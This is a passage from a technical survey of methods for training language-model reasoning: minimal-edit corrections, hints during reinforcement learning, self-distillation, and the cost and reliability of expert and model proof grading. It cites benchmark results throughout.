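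These passages seem to mark points where the student's reasoning could take a new direction. Mahdavi and colleagues counted the tokens where the student's next-token entropy was above 2 nats, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning reduced the number of these tokens from 7.7 to 3.6 per thousand in ordinary text, but increased it from 17.3 to 35.0 per thousand in the paragraphs just after a self-written hint. The student had become more confident in general but more exploratory after these hints. It still assigned the tutor's actual wording a much lower probability than its own, so it wasn't simply reciting the tutor.

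It is less clear that self-written hints improve the proofs. Attempts that contained one had a mean grade of 1.48, and the others 1.00. But the student wrote hints mostly on problems of medium difficulty, where it earned more marks anyway. Among attempts at the same problem, the difference was only 0.16 (0.01 to 0.34).

Masking the hint tokens during fine-tuning would help settle this. Mahdavi and colleagues describe such an experiment but haven't run it. If the scores stayed the same, the benefit would come from the demonstrator's repaired reasoning. Lower scores would be harder to interpret, because the student would have learned how to continue after a hint without learning to write the hint itself.

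## Edit-based training: learning only from the corrected words

SPLICE's student trained on every word of the repaired traces, though most of those words had needed no repair. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (November 2026), Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues also correct a trace repeatedly, but they train the model only on the tokens they changed. A correction averages fewer than two tokens. All the corrections were generated automatically, some by simple programs and the rest by GPT-5.

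The experiment also mostly corrects a different kind of mistake, which is failing to follow instructions about how to reason, such as reasoning in Chinese or without commas. The model can follow these instructions but usually doesn't, so the experiment is a good test of how little text can change a habit, but a weaker test of whether small corrections can teach mathematics.

### Why models ignore instructions about their reasoning

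The instructions come from *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each question comes with one of six instructions: reason in a given language, in capital letters, without commas, within a word limit, in JSON (a format for structured data), or with a fixed disclaimer at the end. Software checks whether the trace complies. Six open reasoning models complied 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the final response. None ever reasoned in capitals or JSON when told to.

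Kwon and colleagues argue that reasoning is easier to audit when it follows instructions. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training a model's reasoning directly, for example to fit a certain style, may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) advises AI developers against training reasoning to "look nice" but accepts that process supervision may turn out to be worth its drawbacks. Yakovleva and colleagues didn't test whether their edits make reasoning less faithful.

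Models fail to follow instructions about how to reason partly because of the first word they write. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B, the main model in the edit experiment, opens its reasoning with "Okay" with a probability of 99.9%. Such instructions lower this only to 99.4%, so a model told to write in capitals usually fails at the first token. Banning "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word raised average compliance with eight of these instructions from 7.8% to 25.4% without any training. Correcting one or two tokens can therefore improve compliance more than the length of the correction suggests.

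### From one violation to the next

The procedure for one training example is as follows:

1. The model receives a question with an instruction and writes a complete attempt.
2. An editor finds the first violation and proposes the smallest replacement that would fix it.
3. The software keeps only the first token of the replacement that differs from the original text. If the model's next token would be the same as before, the software adds another token of the replacement, and so on until the model takes a new path.
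4. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor checks the new version.
5. The loop ends when the attempt complies. The researchers discard it if ten rounds of editing aren't enough.

Scripts make the edits for capitals and commas. They also enforce the word limit by ending the reasoning when it gets too long and starting the answer. GPT-5 makes the edits for languages and disclaimers, and both GPT-5 and a script make edits for JSON. Humans supply only the questions, the instructions and the rules for checking them.

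In the published example, the model should reason in Chinese but answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor replaces the beginning with a little Chinese and lets the model continue. The editor repeats this until the model stays in Chinese by itself. If the model then writes its final answer in Chinese too, the editor makes one last edit to switch it to English. The model wrote nearly all of the finished attempt itself, and it is trained to imitate only the few tokens the editor inserted.

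Let $E$ be the set of edited tokens in an attempt and $C$ the set of tokens that the model wrote after the edits. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C} D_t .$$

The first term makes the corrections more likely. The second penalises drift from the base model but doesn't otherwise reward the trained model for writing the tokens in $C$. In this term, $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the two models at token $t$, which measures how much their probabilities for the next token differ.

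Each term is an average over its own tokens, so the edits have a lot of influence. If six of an attempt's 2,000 tokens are edited, those six determine the whole first term. In ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, they would be 0.3% of the tokens. Their share of the loss would be larger because the model gives them low probability. Van Deventer and colleagues found that all compliant opening tokens together had an average probability below 0.25%, which means a loss of about 6 or more per token. But if the other 1,994 tokens had an average loss of 0.3, the six would still contribute only about 6% of the total.

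The method has two versions. The offline version collects attempts from the base model, edits them once and trains on that fixed set. The online version keeps collecting and editing new attempts as the model changes, much as DAgger keeps collecting expert labels for the situations its learner reaches.

### Compliance and what it cost

Yakovleva and colleagues compared both versions with three other kinds of training. The table gives percentages, averaged over three training runs for each trained model. IMO-AnswerBench measures whether the model can still solve olympiad problems when nobody tells it how to reason.

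| Training of Qwen3-32B | Compliance on ReasonIF | Same instructions, new kind of prompt | New instructions | Correct on IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on the full edited traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on complete GPT-5 responses | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO, rewarding compliance | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
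| Online edits | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

Full-trace fine-tuning reached 40% compliance and offline edits reached 87%, although both used the same edited attempts. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the difference to accurate credit assignment, but it may be largely due to how much weight the edits receive. The base model wrote most of the text in the full traces, so fine-tuning on it also holds the model near its starting point, much as the drift penalty does. Both methods therefore train on the edits and limit drift, but in very different proportions. Full-trace fine-tuning with extra weight on the edited tokens would show whether the other tokens must be left out or whether emphasising the edits is enough.

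Training on GPT-5's responses taught the model compliance well but lowered its score on olympiad problems by 18 points. This agrees with the InT and SPLICE-related evidence that training on text a model didn't write can damage its reasoning. The edit methods lowered the score by 2 to 4 points, and the online model's 2-point drop is within the variation between runs.

The GRPO reward was 1 if the reasoning complied with the instruction and 0 if it didn't, whether or not the answer was correct. This part of the experiment therefore doesn't compare edits with rewarding correct answers. It is another example of what happens when a model never earns the reward.

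| Instruction | Base model | GRPO | Offline edits | Online edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0% | 0% | 75% | 95% |
| Capitals | 0% | 38% | 70% | 96% |
| Word limit | 0% | 65% | 100% | 99% |
| Disclaimer | 7% | 77% | 79% | 94% |
| No commas | 26% | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Language | 44% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

GRPO did about as well as offline edits where the base model sometimes complied. It learned nothing on JSON, where the base model never complied, presumably because every group of attempts had an advantage of zero. Its results on capitals varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 29 points), probably because a run had to produce a success by chance before it could reinforce one, whereas an edit supplies one. A reward for partial compliance, such as the share of letters in capitals, might have narrowed the gap. With a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron, GRPO raised compliance only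 from 8% to 13%, while offline and online edits reached 79% and 96%.

### New instructions

The two edit methods differed most on three instructions that were not in the training data: put a draft answer between tags, divide the reasoning into four labelled sections, and compare two approaches before choosing one. The offline model followed these instructions 68% of the time and the online model 34%, although the online model was better at following the instructions it was trained on.

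Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that once the online model had fixed its most common violations, its new edits mostly addressed its remaining violations of the six practised instructions, while the offline set still covered the base model's full range of failures. They call this explanation likely but didn't test it, so the cause remains uncertain. The two versions also differed in learning rate (the size of each update), which shrank over time in the offline version and stayed constant in the online one.

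Drift from the base model could also be involved. When trained without the drift penalty, the offline model still complied 85% of the time on ReasonIF, but only 30% of the time with new instructions. The online model had the same penalty but may still have drifted further. Measuring the drift in both models would be an easy way to check.

Even 34% is much better than the 5% reached by full-trace fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B, on whole traces edited to follow the six ReasonIF instructions. Training on 240 examples raised average compliance with a different set of instructions from 2.9% to 8.8%. Nishimura-Gasparian takes this effect from so little training as a sign that the models already had the ability.

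### Would it work for mistakes in mathematics?

In the example of multiples of 4 and 6, a minimal edit would change "24" to "12" in step 12. The model would probably then count the 83 multiples correctly, and it would train on a single token. This edit is as small as the edits to capitals and commas.

What the model learns from an edit is less clear. An edit that starts the reasoning in capitals is useful for every question with an instruction to use capitals. The number 12 would be wrong for most other problems, so the model has to learn something more general from that edit, such as taking the least common multiple. InT's tests showed that on the hardest problems the model usually can't finish the argument even after a full replacement step, so edits work best when the model can already do what comes next.

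Someone also has to find the mistake. A script can reliably find a comma, but a false inference may look like a valid one. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested language models as checkers of mathematical steps and found that locating the first error was much harder for them than checking the final answer. The three models tested also rejected valid reasoning with unfamiliar steps 76% to 85% of the time. An editor with this fault would train the model to abandon correct but unusual steps. A reference solution would help, though it may use a different method from the attempt.

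Yakovleva and colleagues made a start on correcting content. They trained the model to draft a response, review it against a requirement that a program could check, such as avoiding a forbidden word, and revise it if necessary. GPT-5.4 acted as editor, correcting mistaken reviews and adding missing ones. On the kinds of requirement used in training, with one requirement per prompt, compliance of the final response rose from 85% to 96%. On other kinds it fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. The model was weak at noticing errors. It flagged and revised 18% of 631 faulty first drafts, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine.

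*Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to geometry problems with diagrams, which small models often misread. A teacher model receives the student's wrong attempt, a description of the diagram and a reference solution, the last two written by language models, and is told to fix the attempt with the smallest possible edits. The researchers compare the probabilities that teacher and student assign to each token of the attempt, without having the teacher write a corrected version. Training then discourages the tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability, about 2% of the total. Correct attempts go through GRPO with a reward for the right answer, so the comparison with outcome-only reward is direct here.

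A 2-billion-parameter student improved from 32% to 55% on the test problems, compared with 45% for GRPO alone. Without the reference solution, it reached 47%. Training collapsed when a random 2% of tokens replaced the selected ones, so the choice of tokens matters. But the advantage over GRPO is fragile. Ye and colleagues tried five weights for the corrections, and only one beat GRPO. The other four gave 37% to 44%. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the lead was only 3.5 points (69.9% against 66.4%).

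Misread diagrams also suit edit-based training, because the error is often a single wrong fact and the arithmetic after it may be sound. Other mistakes affect everything that follows. For these, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trains on the attempt from the first wrong sentence onwards, with guidance from a copy of the model that has seen a diagnosis of the error. Edit-based training instead has the model write a new continuation after each correction.

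Some evidence suggests that training on corrections alone may not help much. In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections that continued from an error. The models became better at predicting corrections for new questions, but they recovered from errors less often than models trained by the standard method, in which a copy of the model that can see the solution guides it throughout. The pilot had only 25 and 20 test questions, and its corrections continued from the error instead of replacing one or two tokens. Still, a lower loss on corrected text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will make the correction when it needs to.

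Edit-based training is least suited to errors of judgement. A model may spend 50 valid steps on an approach that an expert would have dropped after five, or leave out a case that a proof needs. Nothing in such a trace is false, and two experts might disagree about where it went wrong. In mathematics, InT can filter out some bad corrections by checking whether any continuation reaches the known answer. Where there is no known answer, only the editor's opinion would determine what to edit, and training on so few tokens would give each mistaken edit a lot of weight.

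## Hints in the prompt during reinforcement learning

Experts can also put their knowledge in the prompt instead of the reasoning trace. In reinforcement learning with hints, the prompt contains a problem and some help solving it, the model writes the whole attempt itself, and the reward still depends only on the final answer. Nobody has to find the mistake in a long trace. But the model gets no hints at test time, so the method is useful only if what the model learns with hints carries over to problems without them.

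### Starting from the opening of a solution

The simplest hint is the first part of a reference solution. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used hints of this kind to train the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as InT and SPLICE. POPE stands for privileged on-policy exploration, where "privileged" information is available in training but not at test time. The solutions existed before training began and were written by people or taken from another source.

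Suppose the problem about multiples of 4 and 6 were so hard that the model solved it once in 1,000 attempts. Almost every group of eight attempts would then have no success for the model to learn from. If adding the opening of the solution to the prompt ("The numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12") raised the success rate to 10%, 57% of groups would contain at least one success. In a group with exactly one success, the average reward is 0.125, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125.

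The full procedure is as follows:

1. Collect problems that the model fails to solve in 128 attempts.
2. For each problem, try openings of several evenly spaced lengths, and keep the shortest one with which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Put the opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
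4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems.

The solution's words are in the prompt, so training never makes the model more likely to write them. This avoids the damage that fine-tuning on reference solutions caused in the InT experiments.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on 256 hard problems, alone and mixed with 1,000 easier ones. The table gives success rates in percent, all measured without hints. The hard problems in the table are the same ones used for training.

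| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, with and without hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| The same, with hints for the hard ones | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
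| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |

On the hard problems alone, hints raised the success rate of single attempts by two points and pass@16 by almost ten. They mainly helped the model occasionally solve additional problems, and did less to make it reliable.

Hints had a much larger effect when the training set mixed easier problems with hard ones. Without hints, the easier problems almost stopped the model from learning the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which reinforcement learning keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of those where it doesn't yet. Hints let the model earn reward on the hard problems from the start.

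The gains on new problems are less certain. In the mixture, hints made no difference on AIME, where the easier problems had already produced most of the improvement. They added 3.4 points on HMMT, or about one problem in 30.

Qu and colleagues also tried to make the model's attempts more varied without giving it outside information. A bonus for less predictable text made the output increasingly random but didn't make more of the hard problems solvable. Rewarding the model for succeeding at least once per group of attempts didn't help either. On problems this hard, the information in the solution seems to matter more than how widely the model searches.

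### Why the skill can carry over

Training with a hint may not help the model solve problems without one. Each update makes a successful attempt more likely given the problem *and the hint*, but doesn't necessarily make that attempt more likely given the problem alone.

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer in two stages. The hint takes the model to a point from which it can sometimes finish the problem, such as knowing that the overlap is the multiples of 12, and practice makes it better at finishing from there. Without the hint, the model then only has to reach a similar point, which is easier than finding the whole solution by chance.

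The model's tendency to revisit earlier work also helps. If it restates, checks or rederives the hint, it writes out some of the reasoning that leads from the original problem to the hint, and training reinforces that text too.

They tested this with a new prompt instruction telling the model to use the hint silently, without repeating or paraphrasing it. The model then solved more of the hinted problems than with the original instruction, but fewer of the unhinted ones. This supports their explanation and shows that success with hints can be a misleading measure of progress, because a developer who tracked only the training reward would have chosen the worse instruction.

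### Training a model to write better hints

In HiLL, Xia and colleagues train a hint-writing model along with the solver so that its hints can adapt to the solver's current mistakes, which an opening chosen before training can't do. When all eight of the solver's attempts at a problem fail, and only then, the hint-writer produces four hints. The solver makes eight attempts with each hint, and the attempts made with the best hint replace the failed group in the solver's next update. The four hints also form their own GRPO group, which is used to train the hint-writer.

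The reward for a hint must favour help whose benefit survives its removal. Xia and colleagues measure how much a correct attempt $y$ relies on hint $h$ by comparing its probability with and without the hint:

$$\rho = \log P(y \mid x, h) - \log P(y \mid x).$$

If $\rho$ is near zero, the solver might have written the same attempt unaided. If it is large, the attempt depends on the hint. The reward for a hint is then

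$$R(h) = \left[1 - p_h^G - (1-p_h)^G\right]\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho,0)}{T}\right),$$

where $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $\hat\rho$ is the average reliance per token of the correct attempts. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. The second shrinks as reliance grows, at a rate set by $T$, which was 0.3 in the main experiments. A hint that reveals the final answer or a key calculation gets a penalty instead.

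With invented values for reliance, two hints for the multiples problem might compare like this.

| Hint | Successes in eight | Chance of a mixed group | Reliance per token | Second factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check which numbers are in both groups." | 1 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| "Subtract the multiples of 12 from the total." | 4 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The vaguer hint wins, although it helps less often.

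Xia and colleagues support the second factor with a proof. If $p$ is the success rate without the hint and $\rho_c$ is the average of $\rho$ over correct attempts, then

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}.$$

With a hinted success rate of 50% and an average reliance of 2, the unhinted rate must be at least 6.8%. However, this minimum describes the solver before the update, so it doesn't prove that training on hinted attempts will improve the solver. The reward also uses reliance per token, while the proof applies to total reliance. At 0.05 per token, an attempt of 1,000 tokens has a total reliance of 50, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. The evidence for the formula therefore comes from the experiments.

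The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints.

| Training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| HiLL without the second factor | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

When Xia and colleagues left out the preference for low reliance on hints, the solver still achieved most of the gain over GRPO on the Llama model and about half of it on the Qwen model. Its reliance on hints rose steadily during training, but it did better than GRPO on problems without hints.

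Each HiLL update takes 3.8 times as long as a GRPO update with the Llama model and 2.6 times as long with Qwen. Xia and colleagues didn't test how well GRPO would perform with the extra time. They also took the GRPO scores from an earlier paper. When another group later ran both methods on three other models, HiLL led by less than two points on each.

The preference for low reliance made the hints shorter and more conceptual. In one problem, the solver must find the path traced by the intersection of two lines through moving points. HiLL's hint-writer gave an 18-word hint to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. Without this preference, the hint-writer used 108 words to define the coordinates and set up the equations.

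Another published hint nearly gives the answer away and is also slightly wrong. The solver had to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint-writer told it to expect a result "just above 25". An average over all tokens may miss such leaks, because knowing the answer might change the probabilities of only a few tokens.

### How much to reveal, and when to stop

Researchers have chosen the length of hints in several ways. StepHint (2025) uses hints of several lengths, each with a different number of opening steps from a worked solution. QuESTA reduces how much of the solution it reveals over two stages of training. POPE uses one fixed opening for each problem. Qu and colleagues say that earlier work with models that write short answers had to adjust the hint length during training, and argue that a reasoning model doesn't need this because it goes back over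 the hint on its own.

The number of hinted attempts matters as well as their content. Zile Wang, Zijian Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teach to Learn* with HATCH, a method in which one model writes the hints and solves the problems. For each problem it fails, the model writes four hints from the reference solution and trains on eight attempts with each hint.

Measurements by Zile Wang and colleagues support the worry that models come to depend on hints. Hinted and unhinted attempts often pushed the model's parameters in nearly perpendicular directions, so progress on one did little for the other. Using more hints per problem brought faster gains at first, but accuracy without hints later fell, a pattern they call *hinted reward shift*. On problems the model can't solve alone, hints keep producing groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, so hinted attempts can dominate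 the updates.

Their remedy, hint annealing, reduces the weight of hinted attempts as unhinted ones start to succeed. Let $n$ be the share of problems on which every unhinted attempt fails, and $m$ the share with mixed results, both smoothed over recent updates. The advantages of hinted attempts are multiplied by

$$\beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \kappa\left(\frac{n}{n+m}\right)^{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall strength and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls. The best value of $\gamma$ was 5. If $n$ falls from 60% to 20% while $m$ rises from 30% to 50%, the uncapped weight becomes about 70 times smaller.

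They compared several schedules on Qwen3-8B. The scores are average accuracy in percent on nine mathematics benchmarks, without hints.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.6 |
| HiLL | 49.4 |
| HATCH, constant weight on hinted attempts | 45.0 |
| HATCH, weight falling in a straight line | 48.3 |
| HATCH, weight falling in stages | 51.3 |
| HATCH, weight tied to unhinted success | 53.8 |

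In HATCH, hints with a constant weight did worse than no hints. This is the strongest evidence for the objection that models learn to depend on hints. But HATCH trains on 32 hinted attempts for every failed problem, which is unusually many. HiLL trains on eight and never reduces their weight, and it still beat GRPO. POPE also kept its hints throughout, alongside an equal number of unhinted problems. So dependence seems to be determined by the proportion of training that uses hints, and developers can detect it by testing the model without hints during training. However, prompt hints did slightly worse than standard reinforcement learning in the InT experiments, though with different training problems.

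HATCH also gives some evidence about hints written in advance, as a human expert's probably would be. Accuracy reached only 48.8% with fixed hints that a larger Qwen model had written before training. It rose to 50.2% when the current model wrote new hints during training, and to the full 53.8% when the model also learned from how well its hints worked.

### Turning one comment into a signal for every token

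In self-distillation, the model attempts the problem without a hint or other help. A copy of the model then acts as a teacher. It receives the problem, the finished attempt and privileged information, such as a hint, an error message or a reference solution. The teacher computes the probability of each token in the attempt given that information, without writing anything itself. *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, presented at ICML 2026, uses reference solutions as the privileged information.

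If $f$ is the privileged information, the advantage of a possible token $v$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{P(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose an expert comments on the multiples problem that the overlap is the multiples of 12. At step 12, the model had given "24" a probability of 0.60 and "12" a probability of 0.20. With the comment in its context, the copy gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.90. Their advantages are $\log(0.03/0.60) = -3.0$ and $\log(0.90/0.20) = +1.5$, so training discourages the mistake and encourages the correction. In the first eleven steps, the comment changes little and most advantages are close to zero. The one-sentence comment therefore provides the credit assignment that outcome-only reward lacks, even if the attempt fails.

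HiLL uses this same log ratio to measure reliance on the hint, and takes a high value as a sign that a hinted attempt may not transfer. Self-distillation instead makes unhinted attempts more like what the model would write with the information.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The teacher saw error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program if another attempt in the group had produced one. People supplied the problems and tests, and software generated the feedback. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training and testing apparently used the same problems, with half of the tests available during training, so the scores are weak evidence of performance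 on new problems.

Part of the improvement over GRPO came from the feedback and part from assigning credit token by token. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into a single value per attempt, the method still beat GRPO, but by less. The method also needs a model that can make sense of feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes how Cursor used a version of this method to train the coding model in its product. The company placed short hints exactly where an attempt went wrong. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the hint was a reminder of the available tools, and training changed the model's probabilities only for that turn. Cursor doesn't say who or what wrote the hints, or how much they improved the model.

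### When the teacher knows too much

In self-distillation, the model never sees the hint, so it can't learn to rely on one. But its teacher has information that the model won't have at test time. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) relates this to the *imitation gap*, which arises in imitation learning when the expert sees more than the learner will. A driver who can see around a corner has no reason to slow down before it, but a learner who copies that driver without the same view may crash.

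Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found such an effect in models that reason at length. They trained five of these models with a full reference solution as the privileged information. Average accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell for all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. To find the cause, they trained the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) under different teachers.

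| Teacher | Average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| A larger model, without the solution | 39.2% |
| The same larger model, with the solution | 35.0% |
| A copy of the model itself, with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped only when it wasn't shown the solution. Attempts were limited to 4,096 tokens in training and 38,912 in testing, but that mismatch can't explain the difference between the second and third rows, because it applied to both.

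A likely reason is that a teacher given the solution can reach the answer without questioning its steps. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the model wrote "but" as it began to question its work. The teacher with access to the answer gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the model had. After training with a larger teacher that was given the solution, the smallest model wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. Training with the same teacher without the solution barely changed the rate. Kaur and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that using such words less often caused the drop in accuracy.

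Expressing fewer doubts isn't always harmful. Hübotter and colleagues considered it a success that their models' answers were less than a third as long as those of models trained with GRPO. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times and still chose the wrong option. Kaur and colleagues' models also did at least as well as the original models when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse with around 32,000 tokens or more, where the original models had time to use their doubts to find mistakes.

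Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution. Kaur and colleagues also note that a later version of the method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* switches off the teacher's feedback on words that express doubt or reconsideration. An expert's one-line remark about a specific mistake reveals less than a full solution, so it may also do less damage, but Kaur and colleagues didn't test such remarks.

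## What expert annotation costs and how far it can be trusted

In most recent methods, a model reads the failed attempts and people supply only solutions or answers. Whether this is better than having experts read the attempts depends partly on how long experts take and how reliable their verdicts are. Several studies of proof grading have measured both. They collected expert verdicts mainly to test models, but annotators would do much the same work to produce training data.

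### Two and a half hours per solution

In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent competition problems, mostly from olympiads. A contractor, Turing, supplied the 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. An annotator judged every step of a solution, and other people then reviewed the work in three rounds.

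The first reading took an average of 90 minutes per solution and the review took 63, which adds up to 510 hours for 200 solutions. This fits the reported total of over 500 hours, so the 63 minutes probably cover all three rounds. The solutions had 1,860 steps, about nine each, so experts spent an average of about 16 minutes per labelled step. Some solutions took up to four hours.

At that rate, the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K would have taken more than 200,000 hours. Its problems were much easier and its labellers must have worked far faster, but labelling that many steps in olympiad proofs hardly seems feasible.

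### Models doing the same job

Pandit and colleagues gave the same task to 29 models. The table's first two columns show how often a model agreed with the annotators about individual steps. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the model had to identify the first wrong step or state that there was none.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Sound solutions recognised | First wrong step found |
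|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 62% | 79% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 57% | 52% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 48% | 76% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% | 56% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 98% | 1% |

The weaker models accepted almost everything. Qwen's process reward model scored 37.3 here, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, the earlier test of finding the first mistake. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the annotators had the official solutions and the models did not.

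Asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first negative one often worked better than asking directly for the first error. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method raised the average of the last two columns from 52% to 66%. Longer reasoning also helped the gpt-oss models and GPT-5. But for gpt-oss-20b, a majority vote over many quick judgments was hardly better than a single one.

These models are now old, but newer ones still make many mistakes on harder material. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with PhD-level training judged 888 model-written proofs of university and doctoral-exam problems. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs fell from 73% to 55% when it also had to give the right reason, so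 some of its correct rejections rested on the wrong fault. A training hint based on the wrong fault would misdirect the model. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower.

### How often experts agree

Neither of these studies reports how often experts independently reached the same verdict, but two others do, using the olympiad scale from 0 to 7.

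*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs. Five experts with experience in high-level competitions graded the proofs, and 41% were graded by more than one expert. The experts first practised together to align their standards, and discussed any disagreements afterwards.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors by hand that were meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two annotators graded the 48 altered solutions. In a second set, Claude Opus 4.6 inserted the errors, and two experts graded a sample of 50.

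| Proofs | Same grade | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBench, proofs with more than one grader | – | 87.5% |
| Errors inserted by hand | 58% | 85% |
| Errors inserted by a model | 51% | 100% |

Two experts with the same marking scheme gave exactly the same grade just over half the time, but their grades were rarely far apart. Agreement is higher when the only choice is right or wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% for that kind of grading.

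The effect of a one-point difference depends on how the grades are used. If training rewards a proof in proportion to its grade, the difference changes the reward by a seventh. If only proofs graded 7 count as successes, a proof that one expert grades 6 and another grades 7 fails under the first grade and succeeds under the second.

### How close model graders come

Ma and colleagues had models grade the proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows the average difference, in points, between the models' grades and the experts'.

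| Grader | Problem only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

Given both a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3 graded within one point of the experts 76.5% of the time, not far below the 87.5% among experts. The marking schemes helped more than the reference solutions, and they took little extra human work because Gemini wrote them from those solutions. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be good, but they also used them for grading, so a model given the same schemes has an advantage in matching the experts' grades.

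A grader that is often a point off can still be useful for choosing among proofs. When Ma and colleagues' best grader picked one of 16 proofs for each problem, its picks averaged 4.14 points. Experts' picks would have averaged 4.62, and a simple right-or-wrong model grader's picks averaged 2.48.

The proofs with errors inserted by hand were much harder to grade. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, the score used in the exam-marking experiment, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two human annotators reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. The test is small, but it shows how much the choice of proofs matters. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.80 on ProofBench and only about 0.30 on these proofs, though the settings differed somewhat.

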